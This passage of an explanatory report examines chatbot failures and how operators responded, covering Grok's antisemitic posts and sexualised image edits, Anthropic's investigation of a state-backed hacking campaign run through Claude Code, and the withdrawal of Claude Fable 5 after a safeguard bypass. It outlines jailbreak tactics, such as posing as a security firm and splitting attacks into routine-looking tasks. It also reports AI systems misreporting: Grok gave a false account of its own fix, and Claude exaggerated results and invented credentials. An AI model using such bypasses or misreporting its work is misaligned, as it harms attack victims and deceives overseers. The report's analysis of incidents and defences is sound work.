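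In all three cases, it mattered that each output could do little harm. BlenderBot 3 and Bing replied to one person at a time, and Vader to the players nearby, so most offensive replies reached a larger audience only if somebody shared a screenshot or a clip. Tay, by contrast, had posted its replies on a public social network, often naming the people it insulted. An insult from a chatbot is unpleasant, but a few more during an investigation do limited damage.

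The harm was lower for some people than for others. Adults using BlenderBot 3 had accepted a warning, whereas many Fortnite players are children. Epic reduced children's exposure by turning the feature off by default for them and requiring a parent's consent to switch it on. But a clip shared on social media could still reach a child whose parents had not consented.

### Whether the public should find the failures

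Critics object that companies that release a chatbot in this state are using the public as unpaid testers. Users find the faults, put up with offensive replies and write complaints, while the company gets data and a better product. Some of the people affected, including those the stereotypes describe, never agreed to take part. PC Gamer asked how anyone could trust such systems with anything if companies as rich as Disney and Epic could not keep theirs from embarrassing them.

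The companies reply that they can't find every failure alone. Meta AI argued that researchers can't possibly predict or simulate every conversation, and that paid annotators in a controlled setting do not behave like the public. Microsoft wrote that the work "can't be done solely in the lab". Another *The new Bing and Edge* post, published when Microsoft first loosened the Bing cap, added that internal testing would not typically uncover such long and intricate conversations.

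Statistics offer some support for this argument. If a failure occurs in one conversation out of n, the chance of missing it in m conversations is roughly e^(−m/n), which falls to 5% when m is about 3n. Testers therefore need about 3n conversations to be 95% sure of seeing the failure at least once.

About 0.11% of BlenderBot 3's messages were flagged, or one in 900, so some 2,700 messages would probably have included an offensive one. A small team could have generated that many in a few days without a public release. Meta had already warned that the bot could be offensive, but it needed the public to find out how many different ways this could happen.

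Bing's failure was rarer. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of conversations were very long and 1% of those turned hostile, or one conversation in 10,000 overall. Testers chatting like ordinary users would need about 30,000 conversations to expect to see the failure. A tester who suspected that length was the problem could hold only long conversations and would need about 300. Public use is therefore most valuable for finding failures that nobody has thought to look for.

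Microsoft had tested Bing seriously. Its experts began attacking the underlying model in the late summer of 2022 and tested the finished product over many rounds before release. By April 2023, Microsoft was also using a second AI system to simulate users and produce large numbers of test conversations. It could apparently have made some of those conversations fifteen questions long. Because length is so easy to vary, the failure to test it properly looks more like an oversight than a limit of laboratory work.

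The argument from public use is weakest for Vader. Swearing at a character to see whether it swears back is among the first things a teenager would try, and Epic had already written a rule against the character swearing. The route through cigarette slang took more imagination, so it is a better example of something a large crowd finds sooner than a small team.

ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a page from Meta's chatbot researchers, reports that users who agreed to share their data contributed over 353,000 conversations and more than 155,000 pieces of feedback. The researchers used this material to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x, which they found gave safer replies in difficult situations. This is Meta's own finding, and the improvement benefits users of later models rather than those who received the offensive replies. Still, it shows that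 the data was useful for more than public relations.

The companies' reply is most convincing when the release is small, the users know they are testing the system and the operator can change it quickly. Microsoft's waiting list met these conditions fairly well, although people trying a new search engine may not have thought of themselves as testers. The list let Microsoft find the trouble with long conversations before millions more people had access. BlenderBot 3 had the clearest warning of the three, but Meta announced no new measure after the complaints. Fortnite players received Vader as a finished part of a popular game.

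Epic was more cautious with the next version. In June 2025 it said it would share "what we learned from Darth Vader" with the independent developers who build games inside Fortnite, according to CGMagazine's *State of Unreal 2025* (2025). In April 2026, Epic Games (2026) gave those developers a conversation tool for building and testing talking characters, but barred them from publishing the characters to players until a later test version was ready.

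## Grok on X, 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot with its own account on X, the social network Musk also owns. Grok answers users' questions and requests in public posts, so the public can see a harmful reply immediately, as with Tay.

Grok caused two serious incidents within six months. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, and xAI froze the account the same day. From late December 2025, users had it make sexualised images of real people, and X took 11 days to restrict the feature they were using.

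### The antisemitic replies of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that Grok had been "significantly improved", KnowTechie reports. On 8 July, Grok's account praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". One of its replies, quoted by PolitiFact, referred to camps and described the approach as "effective because it's total".

At about 6 pm Eastern time, Grok posted that its earlier replies were an error "from an earlier model iteration". An hour later it posted that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok's replies went out. These posts are poor evidence of what xAI's staff were doing, since a chatbot can generate a false account of how it was fixed. The first also conflicts with xAI's later explanation, which did not attribute the replies to the model. xAI did not answer PolitiFact's questions about its measures.

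xAI froze Grok's X account that Tuesday evening but let people go on using the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. It also deleted posts and revised Grok's system prompt, or standing instructions. Freezing the account was a sensible middle course. It ended the public posts, which did most of the damage, and private users kept their service.

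xAI explained itself late on Friday, in a statement reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The company blamed an update to code that ran before the language model received a request. The update had brought outdated instructions back into use, and these left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. It was active for 16 hours, about as long as Tay was online in 2016.

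The fault lasted 16 hours, so if xAI removed the code at around 6 pm Eastern time, the update went live at about 2 am, when few Americans were awake to see the results. xAI's reaction time was probably shorter than 16 hours, because the company could not react until somebody noticed a bad reply.

Governments also reacted quickly. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after Grok insulted President Erdogan, and Poland reported Grok's remarks about Polish politicians to the European Commission, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

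### Users' share of the blame, and xAI's

In his first explanation, on 9 July, Musk put much of the blame on users, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. Two days later xAI described a fault of its own. KnowTechie adds that the company admitted an "unintended action" had given Grok instructions encouraging it to reject political correctness.

Both accounts can be partly right. Some users did prompt Grok for extremist replies, and others had written the posts that it copied. But extremists had been posting on X long before 8 July, and people had been baiting Grok for as long as it had been on the network. xAI's code did change that night, so the update better explains why the replies appeared when they did. The main weakness of this argument is that it relies on xAI's description of its own software, which no outside investigator seems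 to have checked.

The cause affects what an operator should do first. Microsoft had to work out how thousands of strangers were exploiting Tay, while xAI had a record of its own recent changes. When a chatbot starts behaving badly within hours of an update, rolling back the update is an easy first test. If the bad replies stop, the operator has contained the problem and learned something about its cause. If they continue, the operator has lost little and can still freeze the account.

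### Sexualised images, from late December 2025

In the second incident, users needed no jailbreak to get Grok to alter photographs of people. They replied to a photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly posted the altered picture. Cases had surfaced as early as May 2025, but the requests became a craze in the last week of December.

AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of these showed people who appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The Independent reports that X gave users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December. Users could remove clothes or change poses with it, which made an existing abuse much easier.

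The press took up the story in early January. On 2 January, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to get Grok to put women in bikinis, and French ministers reported the images to prosecutors. Musk treated the craze as a joke. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* notes that he reposted generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

X restricted the feature in two steps:

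- On 9 January it stopped the Grok account from making images for anyone but paying subscribers. Other users received a link inviting them to subscribe.
- On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The first step reduced the number of people who could use the account this way, and it may have deterred some who did not want their payment details linked to such a request. It did not protect the person in the photograph from a user who was willing to pay. Non-subscribers could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's separate website and app.

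### How many images Grok made

Two organisations independently estimated how many sexualised images Grok posted on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from 29 December. It classified the sample with the help of AI and scaled up the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in all. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, most likely contained sexualised images of women.

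| Estimate | Total | Per day | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, women only, nine days | 1.8 million | 200,000 | 8,300 |
| CCDH, men, women and children, 11 days | 3.0 million | 273,000 | 11,400 |
| CCDH, children only, 11 days | about 23,300 | 2,100 | 88 |

A separate count on 5 and 6 January came to 6,700 an hour, or about 161,000 a day. The Reuters count works out to ten a minute, far below CCDH's 190, but it covered only one kind of request in a short window.

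With a sample of 20,000, sampling error could change CCDH's total by only about 1% either way. The total depends much more on CCDH's definition of a sexualized image, which covered any picture of a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would qualify. CCDH also cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or the original photographs, or established whether anyone consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The number of victims in the 3 million images is therefore unknown.

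The figure for children is less certain. It is based on about 100 sampled images, a number inferred from the total, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging from a picture whether somebody is 17 or 19 adds more error. AI Forensics, which used Google's Gemini model to judge age, found that 2% of the images it examined showed people who looked 18 or younger. CCDH's share is about 0.5%, but CCDH counted only sexualised images of children.

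### What each day of delay cost

The table below uses the New York Times and CCDH daily averages to give a rough estimate of how many images Grok made between each of three early signals and the restriction of 9 January. It assumes that Grok made images at a constant rate, which is unlikely because the craze was probably still growing in the first few days.

| Signal | Days until 9 January | Sexualised images in that time |
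|---|---|---|
| 29 December: X launches the editing feature | 11 | 2.2 to 3.0 million |
| 2 January: French ministers go to prosecutors | 7 | 1.4 to 1.9 million |
| 5 January: Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacts X | 4 | 0.8 to 1.1 million |

CCDH estimates that the last four days included about 8,500 images of children. Nobody has published a comparable rate for 9 to 14 January, when subscribers could still use the account.

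Slow detection is an unlikely explanation for the delay. If 41% of Grok's images were sexualised, an employee who looked at 20 at random would almost certainly have seen several. Sexualised images of children were rarer, at about one in 200, so a reviewer would have needed to check about 600 images to be 95% sure of finding one. At the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok posted 600 images in about two minutes.

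Uncertainty about the harm from intervening does not explain it either. Suppose that switching off photo editing for a day without good reason would have done as much harm as 10,000 of these images. At 200,000 images a day, the rule for intervening then favours switching it off once the chance of widespread abuse passes about 5%. By 2 January the abuse was public and the chance was close to 100%.

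xAI also had the means to act, since it had frozen Grok's public account within an evening in July. The difference is probably that the July replies came from a fault xAI wanted to remove, while the images came from a new feature that people were using enthusiastically and that Musk found funny. This is an inference from the timing and from Musk's posts, as neither company has published an account of its decisions in those 11 days.

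### What the restrictions left open

On 15 January Ofcom (2026) called X's new block "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The block covered the Grok account on X. A week later, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app was still undressing people in photographs. By 19 March, xAI had limited image generation on the website and app to paying subscribers.

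Later tests found failures that differences between X and the app could not explain. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images even when testers told it that the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The testers had stated the fact that should have led Grok to refuse, so these were not cases of a filter missing a disguised request. People were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026.

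Blocking new images also did not remove the old ones. According to Particle.news, CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of minors in its sample, which would be about 30 images, were still available after X added its blocks. If the sample was representative, nearly 7,000 of the estimated 23,300 were still up.

In July xAI could leave private chat running without much risk, because an antisemitic reply that one person reads does far less harm than a public post. Treating the two differently worked badly in January, because a user could make a sexual image of a classmate in the private app and send it to the whole school. xAI needed to block such image edits everywhere the model was available.

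### Regulators and courts

Governments in south-east Asia acted first, by cutting off Grok altogether. The slower European investigations were still unfinished in early December 2026.

| Authority or claimant | Action in 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | Blocked Grok between 10 and 16 January | The Philippines restored access on 21 January, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February |
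| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Open, with no findings |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation on 26 January | Open, with no decision |
| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices on 3 February and summoned Musk for 20 April | Musk did not attend, and prosecutors said they would continue |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Investigated Grok's image generation | Found in June that it had broken Canadian privacy law |
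| People shown in the images | Sued in New York, California and Britain between January and June | Apparently unresolved |

Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after the companies announced or promised new safeguards. The blocks also cut off people who used Grok for ordinary purposes. The blocks and Ofcom's investigation probably both added to the pressure on X before its announcement of 14 January, but the public record does not show how much each contributed.

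On 5 January Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users, and on 12 January it opened a formal case. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, and announced on 17 February that its own researchers would test X and Grok from accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. The jurisdiction decision seems to leave the separate Grok app out of the inquiry.

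In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator had found some pornography on X open to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom dropped from the case the duties that protect children from legal but harmful material. It noted that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation.

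If Ofcom finds a breach, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X reply. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

The European case is partly about what X did before launching the features. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before deploying functions that greatly changed those risks. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but that fine concerned advertising records and researchers' access to data, according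 to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it in them. If the Commission accepts a platform's choice of what to assess, a company could leave out its riskiest feature.

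The EU has banned AI tools for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect in early December 2026, and Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps* reports that the Commission immediately asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such tools off their services. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best answer while existing ones go unenforced. The timing partly supports her, since the new ban took effect before the Commission had reached a decision under the older law. But investigators need evidence that will survive an appeal, and X has the right to contest each finding.

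### xAI's defence and the critics' reply

X and xAI have mainly argued that the people who request illegal images are responsible for them. In early January X said that it removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police. It said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 14 January Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. He also accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship".

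The argument that users are responsible has some merit. They chose the victims and wrote the requests, and some of them have committed crimes. By 3 March the Irish police were conducting 244 investigations, about half of them concerning child sexual abuse material. Few people would blame the maker of ordinary photo-editing software for what a customer did with it.

Grok edited the images itself, on X's network, and posted them from its own account, so the company could have refused each request when it was made. Suspending an account happens only after the picture is public, and no team of reviewers could keep up with 8,000 to 11,000 images an hour. If X can recognise an illegal image well enough to punish the user who asked for it, it can in many cases use the same classifier to stop Grok from posting it.

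Musk's statement about naked minors was narrower than the complaint, because many of the disputed pictures showed children in underwear or swimwear. The statement is also hard to reconcile with evidence from outside X. AI Forensics recovered about 800 pieces of content made with Grok's website and app, and judged that almost 10% showed photorealistic, very young people in sexual activity. Musk may not have known of these, and age is hard to judge from a generated picture, but the company could have checked its own logs for such content.

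Vergnolle goes further and argues that the safeguards "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites internal documents that reportedly show Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of monthly users. Her claim about motive is hard to prove from outside the company. The staffing figure, if correct, would help explain why in January Grok still did what users asked, six months after Musk called it too compliant and said xAI was addressing the problem.

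## Anthropic's ten-day investigation of a hacking campaign, 2025

Anyone using X in January 2026 could see what Grok was doing, so X had little to investigate before it acted. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a harder problem in September 2025, when it discovered hackers using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The hackers used many accounts and hid where they were connecting from. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, which makes this the strongest real case for a long investigation. It banned accounts throughout the ten days rather than waiting until it had found them all.

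### What Anthropic did in the ten days

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to GTG-1002, the company's name for a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, a product in which Claude writes and runs programs by itself. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm and presenting the attacks as small, routine tests.

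Anthropic began investigating as soon as it detected the activity in mid-September. It writes that over the next ten days it "banned accounts as they were identified", contacted affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also notified industry partners, which it did not name. It informed victims only "as appropriate", so it may not have contacted some of the intended targets.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress more detail under oath in December. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), an automated system alerted staff, who began investigating immediately. During the ten days, they also added ways to detect similar behaviour. Anthropic collected technical traces of the attacks and took steps to share them with partners, including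 rival AI companies.

Anthropic therefore banned accounts while it investigated, since it could still study what an account had done after banning it. The bans did not affect other customers, whereas withdrawing the whole model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, would have interrupted millions of people.

### What the group achieved, and when

GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made critical decisions, such as whether to move from scanning a network to attacking it. In a shorter account for the public, Anthropic puts the number of these decisions at perhaps four to six per campaign.

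Because Claude worked so fast, each extra day of access was valuable to the hackers. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness and break in. In another, it took two to six hours to copy a database and sort the contents. The people supervising it spent at most half an hour on the two tasks combined. At that pace, the hackers could complete at least two thefts for each extra day an account stayed open, provided the targets were weak enough.

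Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. Seth Magaziner, a member of Congress, asked why this took so long. Graham cited the private network that hid the source of the traffic and the way the hackers had divided up the work.

By a rough calculation, this detection delay probably mattered more than the ten days that followed. If detection took the full two weeks, the group used the same number of accounts throughout, and Anthropic found and banned them at a steady rate, then the average account ran for 14 days before detection and five days after it. About three-quarters of the activity therefore came before Anthropic knew about it. Banning accounts along the way, instead of all at once on the tenth day, prevented an average of five days of activity per account, while detecting the group a week sooner would have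 prevented seven.

Anthropic has not published the figures needed to check this, including the number of accounts, the dates of the bans and how long each account stayed open after staff had linked it to the group. The company may have banned most of the accounts on the first day. The timing of the intrusions is also unclear. In its letter asking Anthropic to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote that several succeeded before the company disrupted the activity, but that could mean before the ten days began or before they ended.

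### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained soon after publication that they could not verify the story. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or file names that other defenders can search for in their own systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

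Graham's testimony a month later partly answers this complaint, because sharing the traces privately helps the companies that receive them. Private sharing does not help a hospital or small business that isn't given the traces, and independent researchers still cannot check Anthropic's findings. Secrecy can protect an ongoing investigation, but that reason was weaker by November, when Anthropic had banned the accounts it knew about. Publishing the traces could still have shown the group how it was caught.

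Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that he was being played by people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies. Anthropic did use the hearing to argue for government testing of AI models and for limits on chip exports to China. LeCun worked for a competitor, and neither company's interests establish what the hackers did.

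The argument about autonomy is more substantial. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refuses to believe that attackers can get so much more out of these models than everyone else. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* adds that researchers had found that AI agents could not complete multi-step tasks without human input.

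That second objection was out of date by the time of the hearing. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told Congress about a Stanford test in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers on a live network. Anthropic also had not claimed that GTG-1002 worked without people. It reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work, which fits the sceptics' experience fairly well.

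The 80 to 90% figure still deserves caution. Anthropic derived it from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but did not publish the calculation. It also greatly overstated the request rate at first, reporting a peak of thousands of requests per second. A day later it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

China's foreign ministry said the country does not support hacking. Graham cited the choice of targets, technical evidence that Anthropic has not released, and the fact that the hackers kept Chinese office hours, lunch breaks and national holidays. That schedule is suggestive but easy to imitate.

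These doubts matter less to the question of timing than the missing dates do. Even if people did half the work instead of a tenth, Anthropic still faced a group with many accounts and had to decide whether to ban the first ones it found before it had found the rest. Without dates, readers have only Anthropic's word that it banned accounts promptly.

### Why defenders sometimes leave an intruder alone

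Computer security specialists have long had an argument for waiting before they shut out a hacker. A hacker inside a company's network often has several ways back in, such as a stolen password, a hidden account and a program that reconnects by itself. If the defenders close the first one they find, the hacker learns that they have noticed and can switch to another. Watching for a while may allow them to find all the routes and close them together.

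Cutting off an intruder can cause damage. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012, gives the example of a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. When staff disconnect the infected computer, the contact fails, which may trigger the program to erase or encrypt the hard drive.

The opposing view is that an intruder does more harm the longer he stays. *Incident Response*, a set of course notes from Portland State University, puts speed ahead of the completeness required in digital forensics, the collection of evidence from computers, because every minute adds exposure.

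Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, the current revision of NIST's guide, give the best reason for taking the mapping seriously. They warn that responders who search only superficially may underestimate an incident and let it continue indefinitely on targets that nobody is monitoring, so they recommend checking other likely targets as well as the known machines. But defenders can do this after cutting off the accounts they know about, so the warning supports thoroughness more than delay.

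The case for waiting is about as strong for GTG-1002 as it could be for any misuse of an AI system. The group was organised and ran many accounts, and if Anthropic had banned one, the hackers would have known they were being investigated. They might then have rushed to copy what they could through the remaining accounts.

Anthropic had an advantage that the owner of an ordinary network often lacks. The hackers had typed their instructions into Anthropic's own product, so if the company kept the logs, it could still read them after banning an account. Leaving the account open to watch it would reveal only what the hackers did next, such as opening another account or approaching a new target.

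One way to compare the options is to count account-days, meaning days on which one account is free to attack. Suppose that leaving an account open for k days exposes n others that Anthropic would have missed, and that each of those would have run for another m days. Watching reduces the total if

n·m > k

If an operator leaves one account active for two days to watch it, and so finds three others a week early, the delay allows 2 account-days of misuse and prevents 21. If the operator would have found the same three accounts from the logs anyway, the delay prevents none. This comparison treats all accounts as equally harmful, and the operator can only guess beforehand how many accounts watching will reveal.

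Claude sometimes reported successes that had not happened, so investigators could not tell from the logs alone which intrusions were real. They had to validate the reported intrusions, which helps explain why the work took ten days, but this was not a reason to leave the accounts open.

Banning accounts also did not remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a hidden user account in the victim's database. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams. Only the victims could remove that access, so telling them quickly was probably as important as the bans.

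The victims needed the time to secure their systems. Coates cited Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches, which found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix weaknesses in the devices that connect their networks to the internet. Attackers can start exploiting a known weakness on a large scale in a median of five days. An operator that kept quiet for ten days to avoid alerting the hackers would have waited twice as long as that five-day median.

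### NIST's advice in 2012 and 2025

In 2012 NIST called waiting "delayed containment". It warned of the dangers and told response teams to consult their lawyers before diverting an attacker into a sandbox. Its warning about liability concerned an organisation whose own system an attacker had taken over.

Graham told Congress that nobody had broken into Anthropic, and that the hackers had misused a service it offers to customers. The liability warning therefore does not fit the case exactly, but the concern behind it is at least as strong, because GTG-1002 was using Claude to attack other organisations from the start. A company that knew this and left the accounts running to learn more would have had trouble justifying that decision to anyone attacked in the meantime.

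In the 2025 revision, Nelson and colleagues repeat the caution about sandboxes and the advice to consult lawyers, but in the same passage they leave out the ban on other kinds of monitoring and the sentence about liability.

NIST says it removed much of the practical detail because methods now change too quickly for a fixed document, which probably explains why the passage is shorter. The deletion does not give companies permission to wait, and it does not protect anyone from a lawsuit, because NIST's advice is voluntary for private companies and does not change liability law.

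The increased length of incidents may matter more. Nelson and colleagues write that organisations in 2012 usually finished responding within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. A company that waits to understand the whole attack before containing any of it could now leave an attacker active for weeks, when it might once have lost only a day, and an attacker using AI would get more done in that time.

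### Whether the argument carries over to public chatbots

The argument for watching depends on the attackers having a hidden structure to uncover. The people who attacked Tay had very little of this. They posted their method on an open forum, where anyone could join in, and most of them had probably never spoken to each other. Microsoft could have traced many of them without learning anything that would stop others.

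Microsoft also could not have gained much by hiding what it knew about the manipulation of Tay. GTG-1002 might not have realised for days that Anthropic had noticed it, whereas a crowd tries a blocked trick again, sees that it no longer works and posts the news, whether the operator blocks it early or late. An operator facing a crowd mainly needs to understand the method, and a few examples are often enough for that. With Tay, one test of the phrase "repeat after me" would have been enough.

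The effect on bystanders is different too. GTG-1002 attacked only about 30 organisations, which had no part in the conversations with Claude but had staff who could act on a warning. Grok's users were making sexualised images of a far larger and unknown number of people. X could not have warned most of those people in time, and a warning would not have helped much once an image was public. Watching for ten days would have done more harm than in Anthropic's case and taught X almost nothing.

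The argument applies better when an organised group uses a chatbot through many accounts, for example to write messages for a fraud. The operator then has a network to map, and banning one account may alert the others. Even then, the operator could ban accounts as it finds them, as Anthropic did, or leave a few open while blocking harmful replies to them. The hackers in GTG-1002 were used to receiving login details that didn't work, so they might have taken some time to notice that Claude had stopped being useful. Anthropic does not report leaving accounts open in this way.

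A drawback of banning either an organised group or a crowd is that the operator can no longer watch people who move elsewhere. Graham told Congress that Anthropic caught the hackers because they had to use an American model, and that it would not see attacks run on a Chinese one. Leaving the accounts open would have let Anthropic watch the group for longer, but only while Claude went on helping it. Sharing the traces with other AI companies was better, though it works only if the group moves to a company that receives them.

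## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every user of its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it, whereas in 2025 it could ban the hackers' accounts and keep Claude running for everyone else. The US government forced the withdrawal after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of the model's safeguards. Nobody had shown publicly that an attacker had used the method to do harm. Fable 5 stayed offline for more than 18 days, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the bypass justified the withdrawal.

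### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers in.

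Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports most of the events up to the withdrawal, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the later dates. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives the exact time of the order.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June, night | Amazon calls government officials about its report |
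| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model |
| 12 June, 1:00 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations |
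| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards normally blocked. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

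The directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either version. US export law treats giving a noncitizen access to a controlled technology as an export, even inside the country, as Kahn (2026) explained in Fortune. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need such checks.

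The government seems to have intended the total shutdown. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a commentary highly critical of the government, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the order meant the company could not keep the model available. Lutnick replied, "That's the point." According to Nolan, the US had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

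### Whether Anthropic had refused to recall the model

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on 13 June that the government had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces his account. An official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic on Friday.

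People close to Anthropic say instead that the company heard nothing about a national security threat before the 1 pm call, and that the callers gave no details. This is hard to reconcile with hours of talks before the call, unless officials had asked for a withdrawal without explaining why.

Even on Anthropic's side of the story, the 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 pm, and Fable 5 was still online when the directive arrived almost three hours later. The reports that Anthropic declined to recall the model are therefore probably right in substance. It is still unclear whether Amodei refused outright or was still asking for evidence. Anthropic's timeline mentions no request between the release and the directive.

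### How the safety margin works

Fable 5's classifiers checked requests and replies for dangerous material. When they flagged either, the service passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists computer security, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) as the subjects that could trigger this handover. Anthropic told Fortune that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions ran without a handover (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

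Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones. Looking for vulnerabilities is ambiguous because defenders and attackers both do it, while building a chain of exploits is harmful. The classifiers block ambiguous and harmful requests, as well as many that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

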